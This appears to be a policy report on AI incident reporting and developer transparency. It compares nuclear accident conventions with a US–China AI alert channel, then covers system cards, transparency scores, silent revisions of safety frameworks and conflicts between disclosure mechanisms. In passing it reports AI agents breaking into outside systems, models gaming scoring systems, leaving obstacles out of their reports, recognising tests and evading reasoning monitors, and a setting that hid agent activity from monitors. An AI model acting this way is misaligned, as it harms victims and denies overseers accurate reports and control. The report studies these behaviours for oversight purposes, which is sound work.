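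If an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release could cross a border and affect another country's safety, the country where it happened must notify those that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It immediately reports what happened, where and when, then sends further details as it learns them, such as the probable cause, the size of the release, the weather and any protective measures. Each country also names a contact point that is available at all hours, and must respond promptly when an affected country asks for more information.

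The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. No country had issued a warning under the convention, and none admitted releasing it. Olivier Masson and a large group of scientists concluded in 2019 that it had probably come from the southern Urals in Russia, which Russia denied. A country that expects its neighbours to detect an accident has less to gain from hiding it.

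#### The US–China channel

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a dialogue on AI risks and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House referred to "super intelligence" while China kept "AI". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the American claim that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The difference in wording could lead officials to disagree later about whether the agreement covers less capable systems.

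*US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a modest step towards joint testing, though neither country would have to show the other a model.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi called for stronger communication and coordination to keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

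The clearest new commitment concerned military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in decisions on major military operations. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this commitment, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

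The two governments have therefore agreed that an alert channel should exist, but have published very little about how it will work.

| | Nuclear convention | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Treaty with more than 120 parties | Agreement between two leaders, announced in separate statements |
| What triggers a warning | A release that could cross a border and affect another country's safety | A serious incident, with no public definition |
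| How soon | Immediately | Promptly, according to Bessent |
| Contents | A detailed list in the treaty | No public list |
| Who answers | Named contact points, at all hours | No public information |
| What follows | Updates and answers to questions | No public procedure |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, asked which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, still found no public answer, and the reports from Shenzhen did not contain one.

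Staffing matters because a warning is useless if it does not reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia weeks in advance. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile, and aides activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. A channel for AI warnings that connects two diplomats could fail in the same way if neither can quickly reach the engineers defending a power grid.

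The threshold could follow the nuclear model by covering any case in which an agent has probably entered another country's non-public systems or disrupted an important service there. OpenAI's access to the Australian health-statistics portal would meet this test, but the flood of messages on the German wiki probably wouldn't. Some serious events would need to be covered even if they didn't meet this test. If a developer lost control of a copy of its model and didn't know where it was, other governments would want to know before it appeared on their computers.

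However, a government can only pass on what it knows. If OpenAI had not told the US government about the Australian breach, the US could not have warned Australia, even with a perfect channel between them. An international duty to warn would therefore need a domestic duty for developers to report the same events.

### Secrets, host countries and false alarms

Governments may refuse to share information that could help a rival. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that he was "not looking to open it up". Such reluctance is a serious obstacle to joint testing of unreleased models, because even a summary of the results could reveal what the models can do.

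This objection is much weaker against an alert channel, because a warning can give the time of an intrusion, the addresses the agent used and the systems it entered without describing how the developer trained the agent. The nuclear convention contains a similar compromise, letting countries decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. If a warning would reveal an unfixed weakness in widely used software, the sender could tell the supplier first and give the other government only enough information to protect itself.

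Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests that the United States and China begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. They might compare how they keep logs, or how they stop agents from reaching the internet during a test. Later, the encrypted method that AVERI used with Google might allow one country's testers to examine another's model without copying it. The developer and its government would both have to agree, which is unlikely soon if the countries are rivals but more plausible if they are allies.

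Reciprocal review is also difficult because the United States and China host nearly all frontier developers. Most countries have airlines and banks, so governments that inspect others in aviation or finance expect to be inspected too. Kenya can contribute languages and expertise to a joint AI test, but it has no frontier developer to open to review in exchange. The host countries could decide that review gives them extra work and little benefit. The United States was not on the participant lists for the last two exercises, which suggests that membership alone will not keep an important country involved.

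Countries without developers have some leverage because they are customers. Thailand changed its aviation system after other governments restricted its airlines, and the EU's market is large enough for AI companies to accept conditions they dislike. Smaller countries would have more influence if they acted together. Countries with developers also need warnings from each other. Bessent has complained that dangerous Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, and American companies would benefit if China reported such a model early.

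A country does not have this leverage over models that a developer keeps for internal use, because it can only threaten to exclude products that the developer wants to sell there. A fully voluntary system would therefore work less well for internal prototypes, like the one that took part in the Hugging Face breach, than for released models.

Warnings may also be wrong. In June 2008, a coolant leak at Slovenia's Krško nuclear plant led to an alert across the European Union, although no radioactive material escaped into the environment. Slovenian officials first told Austria that the event was an exercise. The alarm caused some embarrassment and annoyance, but Europe's governments kept using the system. An occasional false warning does less harm than a late one, as long as recipients do nothing irreversible in response.

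Deliberately misleading warnings are more dangerous. A government could exaggerate an incident to persuade a rival to pause its work, ask questions to learn about the rival's defences, or attack a target and blame a runaway agent. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, also fears that one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing could have spent a week looking at traffic from American servers before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

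A channel could reduce that danger if governments used it to ask questions as well as send warnings. Beijing could send the addresses and times of the attack and ask whether an American developer recognised them. Washington could pass them to developers, who would search their logs. If the accusation were false, the developers would find no matching records, although Beijing would have to trust that they had searched properly.

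Warnings should also contain details that the recipient can check on its own systems, and distinguish suspected incidents from confirmed ones. A government that blamed an attack on a runaway agent would have to supply logs as evidence, and would still be responsible for the damage. These precautions would make honest mistakes easier to correct, but they would not stop a determined liar, because logs can be forged and AI has no equivalent of the radiation detectors that exposed Chernobyl. The two governments could find many honest mistakes in advance by rehearsing an invented incident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly does for nuclear accidents.

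## Public reporting by developers

A warning between governments reaches only officials. Others who want to judge a model's safety, such as a hospital choosing software or a journalist checking a company's claims, depend mainly on what the developer publishes. Developers now publish a great deal. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card for those models, notes that the card is more than 200 pages long. However, developers choose most of the contents of these documents and do most of the testing reported in them.

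### What developers publish

Safety frameworks began in 2023 as voluntary documents. Most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a few also cover discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. They differ in how often the developer tests its models, how much safety margin it leaves before a dangerous threshold, and how drastic a response it promises. Some developers would only pause development, while others might delete the model's weights.

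System cards describe particular models. A risk report, such as the one Anthropic published in August 2026, assesses dangers and safeguards across a developer's models. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice have made parts of this reporting a duty.

| Document | What it covers | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Thresholds, tests and promised responses | Reviewed at least yearly under both regimes | The public in California; the AI Office in the EU |
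| System card | A model's tests, risks and safeguards | Usually with the model's release | The public |
| Risk report | Risks and safeguards across several models | On a schedule the developer sets | The public |
| SB 53 transparency report | Intended uses and restrictions; for large developers, also risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | By the time a new or substantially modified model is released | The public |
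| EU model report | Risk assessment, safeguards and how the developer uses the model | Normally by the time the model goes on the EU market | The AI Office; the public may receive a summary |

In California, a system card can also serve as the transparency report. The state can also fine large developers for failing to publish a required document or for making materially false statements about compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue for these violations. Under the EU Code, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, so the European public may see less than the AI Office does.

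SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they make a model available to others. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. Withholding it was the cautious choice, but it also meant that OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report on the model.

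Singer and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November California officials recommended going further, with safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

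### What an outsider can check in a system card

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the accompanying GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. The claims below come from thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes and criticises the card's main claims.

| OpenAI's claim | How far an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| The models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work | Largely, by giving them tasks with a planted obstacle |
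| OpenAI adjusted what they refuse after their resistance to jailbreaks fell | Partly, by attacking the released models but not the earlier versions |
| They are OpenAI's most capable released models for cybersecurity | Partly, because safeguards may block the hardest tasks |
| Astra shows more signs of knowing that it is in a test | Partly, through its behaviour but not its full reasoning |
| Astra is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests | Very little, without access to that reasoning |
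| Controls protect OpenAI's own use of the models | Not at all from outside |
| The models' biological capabilities are "High" but not "Critical" | Very little, because OpenAI sets the thresholds and makes the judgement |

Several of these claims are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes them more credible, because a company has little reason to invent a fall in jailbreak resistance. But a reader still can't tell whether OpenAI found the full extent of a problem.

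Outsiders also check some released models. The security company Gray Swan tested how often models exploit a flaw in a scoring system instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited such flaws least often, in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%, according to UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and controls their conclusions. It also develops safety tests with Nvidia, but one of Nvidia's models was among the worst performers, so this relationship did not obviously lead to a favourable result. Astra's low rate is encouraging, though harder to interpret if the model often recognises when it is being tested.

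Some claims in system cards rest on work by outsiders that the public cannot repeat. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. These evaluations give readers more reason for confidence than OpenAI's word alone, though OpenAI's contracts place limits on the evaluators.

Readers must take other judgements almost wholly on trust. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company had assessed an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". Readers can examine the reasons Anthropic gives, but they cannot search its internal logs for evidence against them. A product's safeguards also limit what outsiders can check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and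 blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so outsiders who test it cannot see everything the underlying model can do.

The information a developer withholds is harder to list, because readers may not know it exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company redact or summarise its results. Detailed biological test questions are obvious candidates for redaction, but basic technical facts are often missing too. In the 2025 transparency index described below, OpenAI scored no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

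### Models used inside the company

In the September card, OpenAI devotes less than a page to its internal use of Astra and nearly 30 pages to whether people and monitors can follow the model's reasoning. The tests in the longer section also matter for internal use, but readers can't learn from them what OpenAI lets the model do in its own systems.

The leading proposal for filling this gap comes from Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They concentrate on models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or generating training data. Their definition includes models that the public can also use, because a released model may have far more dangerous permissions inside the company than outside it. They propose questions in four areas:

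- **Capabilities:** How do the internal models differ from public ones, and what share of the company's computing for running models goes to them?
- **Use:** Do they work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training system does a human expert review?
- **Safeguards:** Has the company tried to make a model consistently fool its monitors?
- **Governance:** Who has access, which uses are forbidden, and what will staff do if a model behaves worryingly?

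Charnock and colleagues mainly argue for what developers should disclose. They did not measure how many developers answer these questions, but they found scattered disclosures. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. Anthropic has said that its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development, and that staff who used Mythos Preview reported an average fourfold increase in productivity.

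These statements show that models help build their successors, but not how much freedom they have when doing so. Existing law only partly covers this. The EU Code requires model reports to describe how the developer uses a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but those reports go to the AI Office, not the public. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk are also confidential.

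### What the scores measure

Two projects have tried to score companies using the information they publish. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, examined the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. One researcher scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, others reviewed the scores, and the team weighted them to produce a total.

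Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have improved a lot by copying one another. All twelve companies scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would accept, and none scored above 10% on processes for finding new kinds of risk.

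These scores measure written commitments. A company can score well by promising a test and then set the threshold too high, or never run the test. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A company with good unwritten practices would get little credit. The scores also depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it counted research and other evidence as well as frameworks.

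The other project, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers a wider range of subjects. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data and computing to safety tests and the effects of models after release. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't. The companies then had a chance to clarify their practices.

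The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index fell to about 41 out of 100, from 58 in 2024. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google six and Anthropic five. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers often described their safety tests, but rarely in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not tell how much a good result reflected memorised answers.

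Not all of the fall reflects increased secrecy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. Only 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit reports, down from 74%, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. But some disclosures did disappear. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the December 2025 results as the latest, so there is no comparable score for the year in which the major incidents became public.

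Neither score measures safety. A company could disclose every indicator about a dangerous model and score 100 on the index. The framework scores come closer to measuring safety, since a firm promise to pause could prevent harm, but only if the company keeps it. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest framework scores and then disclosed most of the best-known incidents of 2026. Both companies had searched their records for incidents, so these disclosures don't show that their frameworks failed more than others.

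### Changes that readers don't hear about

Outsiders can hold a developer to its safety framework only if they notice when the developer changes it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers disclose such changes. It collected 43 versions of safety frameworks from twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. It counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose or what would follow.

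He then read whatever the developer had published about the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and asked whether a reader would learn of each change. For eight of the pairs the developer had published an account. These pairs contained 392 material changes:

| How the developer's account treated the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
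| Mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not what changed or in which direction | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's "silent revision rate" is 30% if partial mentions count as disclosure and 64% if they don't. The 64% figure depends on how finely he divides commitments, because a changelog is more likely to mention a section than every promise in it. The rate fell to 49% when he counted by section.

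Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Developers also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, just under half of all the changes were weakenings. Weakenings were harder to notice than strengthenings, since 70% of them were silent under the stricter definition, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

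For instance, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework defined a threshold for AI research partly by an example, a doubling of the recent rate of progress. The next version removed the number, while the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without the number, outsiders would find it harder to show that a model had crossed the threshold. xAI published no account of its revisions. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework had specific thresholds, Grok 4 exceeded them on cybersecurity tests in July 2025, and the final version left them out that August.

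Zhu does not infer a motive for the omissions. People writing a changelog may simply remember the parts they are proud of. A serious weakness of the method is that no other human independently coded the changes. Zhu used Claude models to help with the coding and to check it, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. Two other Claude models often coded changes differently from him on whether they were fully or only partly announced, but their strict rates on a sample of changes, 52% and 55%, were close to his 58%. The size of the problem is uncertain, but developers clearly leave out many changes.

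The laws have not solved this. California requires a developer to publish a changed framework within 30 days and justify the change, but the developer can do so in general terms without listing what changed. The EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, which leaves room for similar omissions. Zhu found a strict rate of 60% for revisions completed before 2026 and 67% for later ones. The sample of three pairs before and five after is too small to judge the laws, but it shows no sign of improvement.

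He proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. They could do most of this by publishing a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes. A redline does not show which edits matter, so readers would still need the list when the redline is long.

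System cards also change after publication, and Anthropic has shown how to record the changes. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the company added a list of corrections. Most concerned details such as chart labels, but Anthropic had also changed one of the model's safeguards and rewritten the card's description of it, so anyone relying on the first version would have been misinformed about that safeguard.

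### How publication could change what developers do

Publishing a fact does not make anyone safer unless somebody acts on it. Six groups could put pressure on a developer:

- **Buyers** can choose another product or demand better safeguards. In the transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others on how they build their models, perhaps because business customers ask more questions.
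- **Investors** can sell shares or ask for changes. US securities law punishes misleading statements that matter to them, so what Anthropic publishes about safety will carry more legal risk once it is a listed company.
- **Insurers** can charge more for weak controls, if the documents are specific enough to compare.
- **Courts** can treat a published commitment as evidence of what the company knew it should do.
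- **Journalists** can compare a company's claims with incidents and earlier versions.
- **Rivals** can copy good practice. They can also copy bad practice, and several frameworks judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, which could weaken standards across the industry.

There is little direct evidence on how well any of this works for AI. Restaurants and hospitals have a longer record.

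#### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades to display in their windows, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more out of 100. Inspectors had already been scoring restaurants, but few customers saw the scores. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose afterwards and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene. It also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

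The health result has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader used better data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. Illness then fell in neighbouring counties too, although they had not changed their grading. The better scores are also ambiguous, because many restaurants scored 90 or just above, and inspectors may have been reluctant to deny them an A.

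The case still shows that customers can respond to a simple grade if they see it when choosing. A restaurant's grade comes from a public inspector and fits on one card, whereas AI developers mostly grade themselves, in documents that few customers have time to read. But giving each model a single letter grade would be risky. The Los Angeles grades suggest that companies and inspectors would focus on the boundary between A and B, and no one has shown that an A for AI safety would mean fewer accidents.

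#### Hospital report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see risks that were not in the records. A surgeon could therefore improve a published score by turning away a patient who was sicker than the data showed.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 2% risk of death and ten with a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 3.8%. If the surgeon refuses the ten, the rate falls to 2% without any improvement in the surgery. Adjusting for risk should remove the advantage of refusing them, but it can't if the two groups look the same in the records.

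*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards. It found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall treatment cost more and health outcomes became worse, particularly for sicker patients. The paper concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Meanwhile, Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery had fallen by 41% in three years. Some of that improvement may have been real, but the figure covered only patients who had surgery, so it left out the harm to those who didn't.

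### What AI developers might avoid

An AI developer has more freedom than those surgeons because it can choose the test as well as the model it tests. If a bad result brings headlines, lawsuits or a delayed release, the developer can avoid one in several ways that are hard to detect.

A developer could leave out a test for a danger that no rule mentions. It could also run the test badly, for example by giving an agent one hour instead of ten to complete an attack, and then truthfully report that the model failed. It could keep its most worrying model for internal use, for which California requires no public report. Its staff could also discuss a worrying result in a meeting and leave no written record for an auditor or court.

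It is hard to know how often this happens, because a test that nobody ran leaves little trace. The frameworks' near-zero scores for finding new kinds of risk fit the concern, but they could equally reflect how young the field is. OpenAI's latest card is some evidence against the concern, because the company disclosed both the fall in jailbreak resistance and that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Thezvi praised OpenAI for admitting the latter instead of dodging it. If readers punish every admission equally, developers will have less reason to be candid.

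The hospitals' experience suggests several remedies. Someone other than the developer could choose some of the tests, so that the developer could not avoid the difficult ones. Developers could also report how much time and computing they gave each test, and which planned tests they dropped. Readers could then tell whether a model failed a test after a serious attempt or after little effort. Readers comparing two companies' failure rates should also compare the difficulty of their tests. None of these remedies would reveal a result that nobody wrote down, so developers need a separate duty to keep records.

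### Attackers, trade secrets and bland text

Developers object that detailed safety reports, like detailed incident reports, would help attackers, and that competitors could learn from details about training. Charnock and colleagues agree that both are risks, and add that rivals might speed up if they learned that a company was moving much of its computing power to internal research.

Developers can delay publishing information that will soon stop being sensitive. They can fix a weakness before describing it publicly, as software companies do, or wait until a model launches to say which family it belongs to. But they may never fully fix the weakness, and people remain at risk while they wait, so developers need a deadline by which they must publish or explain why they haven't.

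A summary can reveal a result while protecting the method behind it. For example, a company could publish the share of its computing that goes to internal models without revealing how many chips it owns. But a summary can also be too vague to reveal anything. Another California law, AB 2013, requires a "high-level summary" of training data covering twelve kinds of information. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* points out that neither the law nor official guidance specifies how much detail is enough. A description such as "a mixture of public, licensed and synthetic data" might draw no objection yet tell a copyright owner almost nothing.

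Legal risk makes vague wording more attractive to developers. A large developer can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to replace "we will" with "we may consider". Stelling and colleagues found such wording in most frameworks, often on the most important points, such as whether to pause development. Questions that need a specific answer leave less room for vagueness. A developer can write several pages about its "robust human oversight", but if it is asked what percentage of changes to its training system a human expert reviewed last month, it must give a number, refuse or risk lying.

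Marked redactions are the best way to protect details that must stay secret. SB 53 allows redactions that protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. An investigator can later compare the two versions. A summary, by contrast, can leave out the same fact without showing that anything is missing. However, the duty to describe redactions applies only to what a developer removes from a document, so it doesn't cover information the developer never included.

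## How the mechanisms support and obstruct one another

Legal risk makes developers' published documents vaguer and also affects what developers tell regulators, evaluators and competitors. A change to one mechanism can therefore strengthen or weaken another. If an authority publicly names every company that reports an incident, the public learns more from each report, but the authority may receive fewer reports. Incident reports also help evaluators by giving them real behaviour to test for, as Hoefer points out.

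### When a developer would report an incident

The earlier example of a safe harbour compared the cost of reporting an incident, R, with the average cost of hiding it, qH, where q is the probability that outsiders discover the incident and H is the cost if they do. A company that cared only about money would report when R is less than qH.

Evaluators and publication also affect this choice. The numbers below are invented, and H is always 50. The safe harbour reduces the loss from reporting by 6, and publishing the company's name increases it by 10.

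| Mechanisms in place | R | q | qH | The company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | Conceal |
| Safe harbour | 4 | 0.1 | 5 | Report |
| Evaluators | 10 | 0.3 | 15 | Report |
| Evaluators and published names | 20 | 0.3 | 15 | Conceal |
| Evaluators, published names and safe harbour | 14 | 0.3 | 15 | Report |

If the authority does not publish names, either a safe harbour or evaluators would be enough to make this company report. If it does publish them, the company reports only when both are in place, unless evaluators raise q above 0.4.

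Evaluators raise q only if they can report their findings outside the company. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, though the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade more companies to host evaluators. But an evaluator who finds a concealed incident and can tell only the developer does not increase the developer's risk in concealing it.

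A company can also avoid finding incidents. Suppose it loses only 20 when outsiders discover an incident it honestly missed, because nobody can accuse it of a cover-up. With evaluators, missing the incident costs the company 6 on average (0.3 × 20), while finding and reporting it costs at least 10. The company would report the incident if it knew about it, but it saves money by not looking. The safe harbour makes looking worthwhile if the search costs less than 2.

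The terms of a safe harbour can encourage companies to look for their own violations. Brundage and colleagues describe one that protects companies if they discover a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, so a company that never audits itself could not claim the protection.

### Four channels that depend on the same logs

One reason to have several mechanisms is that each may catch failures that the others miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four mechanisms each catch half of all failures. If they miss failures independently, about 6% of failures (0.5⁴) will get past all four, and at least one mechanism will catch the other 94%.

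Now suppose that all four channels depend on the developer's logs, and that the logs exist for only 70% of failures. The channels still catch 94% of the failures with logs but none of the others, so they catch 66% overall. A fifth channel that used the same logs would raise this to 68%, and adding more such channels could not raise it above 70%. Replacing one of the four with a channel that did not need the logs would raise the total from 66% to 81%, and keeping logs for 90% of failures would raise it to 84%.

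The real mechanisms largely share this weakness. A developer writes its incident reports and system cards from its own records, METR and Redwood's investigators read transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and a government can warn its neighbours only about what a developer or victim has told it. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, compare the missing AI incidents to criminologists' "dark figure", the crimes that never enter official records. They note that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases, and that Anthropic's first search missed one of four incidents. These figures make complete records look unlikely, but they cannot replace the invented 70% because they do not measure what share of all failures has usable logs.

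Lemieux and Abouzeid also identify two sources that did not depend on the developer's records. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests, so it knew how many runs had gone well and how many had gone wrong. Transluce used traces that agents had left in public, and found that agents had probed public data providers for weaknesses in March 2026, two months before the earliest activity then known. Wei and Heim add users and victims as possible sources of reports.

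Victims' logs are the best independent check on a developer's account because an agent usually cannot edit them, but they can be deleted before a developer gives notice. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar advises companies to check an agent's account of itself against the log of the system it entered. He puts OpenAI's delay in notifying Australia at 84 days, and says Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May. A victim that deleted its logs after 60 days would have lost the evidence in both cases.

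### Candour against accountability

Stricter accountability leads companies to send fewer and less revealing confidential reports. Stronger protection for candid reporting weakens public reporting and victims' claims.

In aviation, EU Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with the compulsory removal of identifying details. It also follows a principle called "just culture", under which employers do not punish staff for honest mistakes but can still punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, cites the regulation and suggests a similar approach for incident reports under the EU's AI Act.

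Removing names would protect an engineer better than a developer, because there are only a handful of developers. A rule for AI could therefore require the company to report the facts under its own name and let its engineers explain their decisions in a separate, voluntary, anonymous statement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a different combination of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. The users' reports would also help the authority check what the developer had said.

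An authority can also choose which companies to name publicly. Naming a company that reports an incident raises R, while naming one caught hiding an incident raises H. If the second kind of naming raised H from 50 to 70 in the illustration, the expected loss from concealment would be 21 with evaluators in place, and the company would report even if its loss from reporting were 20. The public would wait longer to learn which honest companies had incidents, although the victims would hear at once.

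The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers will share less with one another if doing so exposes them to reporting requirements. Its members would benefit from an exemption, but the concern is reasonable, since a company may stay silent if warning others means it must also file a formal report. A full exemption would go too far, because competitors could then know about a dangerous failure while the authority did not. A better rule would base the duty to report on the event itself, whether or not the company had warned a competitor.

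### Depth of access against independence

Evaluators learn more as a company gives them more access, but they also come to depend more on its goodwill, so their findings lose some credibility. The pollution auditors in Gujarat showed how much that dependence can distort results. Evaluators who keep their distance, however, miss problems that only an insider could find. One such problem, which METR found at Anthropic, was that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitors ignored it.

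Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and requiring them to disclose financial, professional and personal ties. Each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems, but METR's employee found the weakness at Anthropic within a three-week visit, so rotating evaluators every six months or every year would probably leave enough time for such discoveries.

Deep access can also weaken the other mechanisms. Employees who know that an evaluator can read their messages may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Regulators and courts, as well as the evaluator, would then have a less complete written record. Clear rules on what evaluators may repeat could reduce this problem. For instance, the rules might let evaluators report that nobody read an alert but bar them from naming the engineer on duty.

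If an evaluator discovers a problem, the company may have to report it as an incident, which gives the company a reason to keep evaluators away from its worst problems. A safe harbour that covered incidents evaluators find, as well as those the company finds itself, would reduce this incentive.

### Speed against accuracy

Alerts and notices to victims become less useful if they are delayed until investigators know why an incident happened. A hospital whose files an agent has copied cannot wait weeks to learn the agent's motive. But public reporting becomes less reliable if it includes guesses about the cause. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis will produce premature reports. The Hugging Face breach supports this point, because outside investigators later disputed OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive.

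Some causes of an AI incident may stay uncertain even after a long inquiry. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a workshop on AI incidents that NIST held in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Participants discussed the difficulty that an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident.

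A first notice can be limited to what the developer has observed, such as which systems an AI agent entered and when. The developer can add a suspected cause if it labels the cause as suspected, and can correct it later without penalty. The authority should keep every version, because a developer could otherwise use corrections to rewrite its original account.

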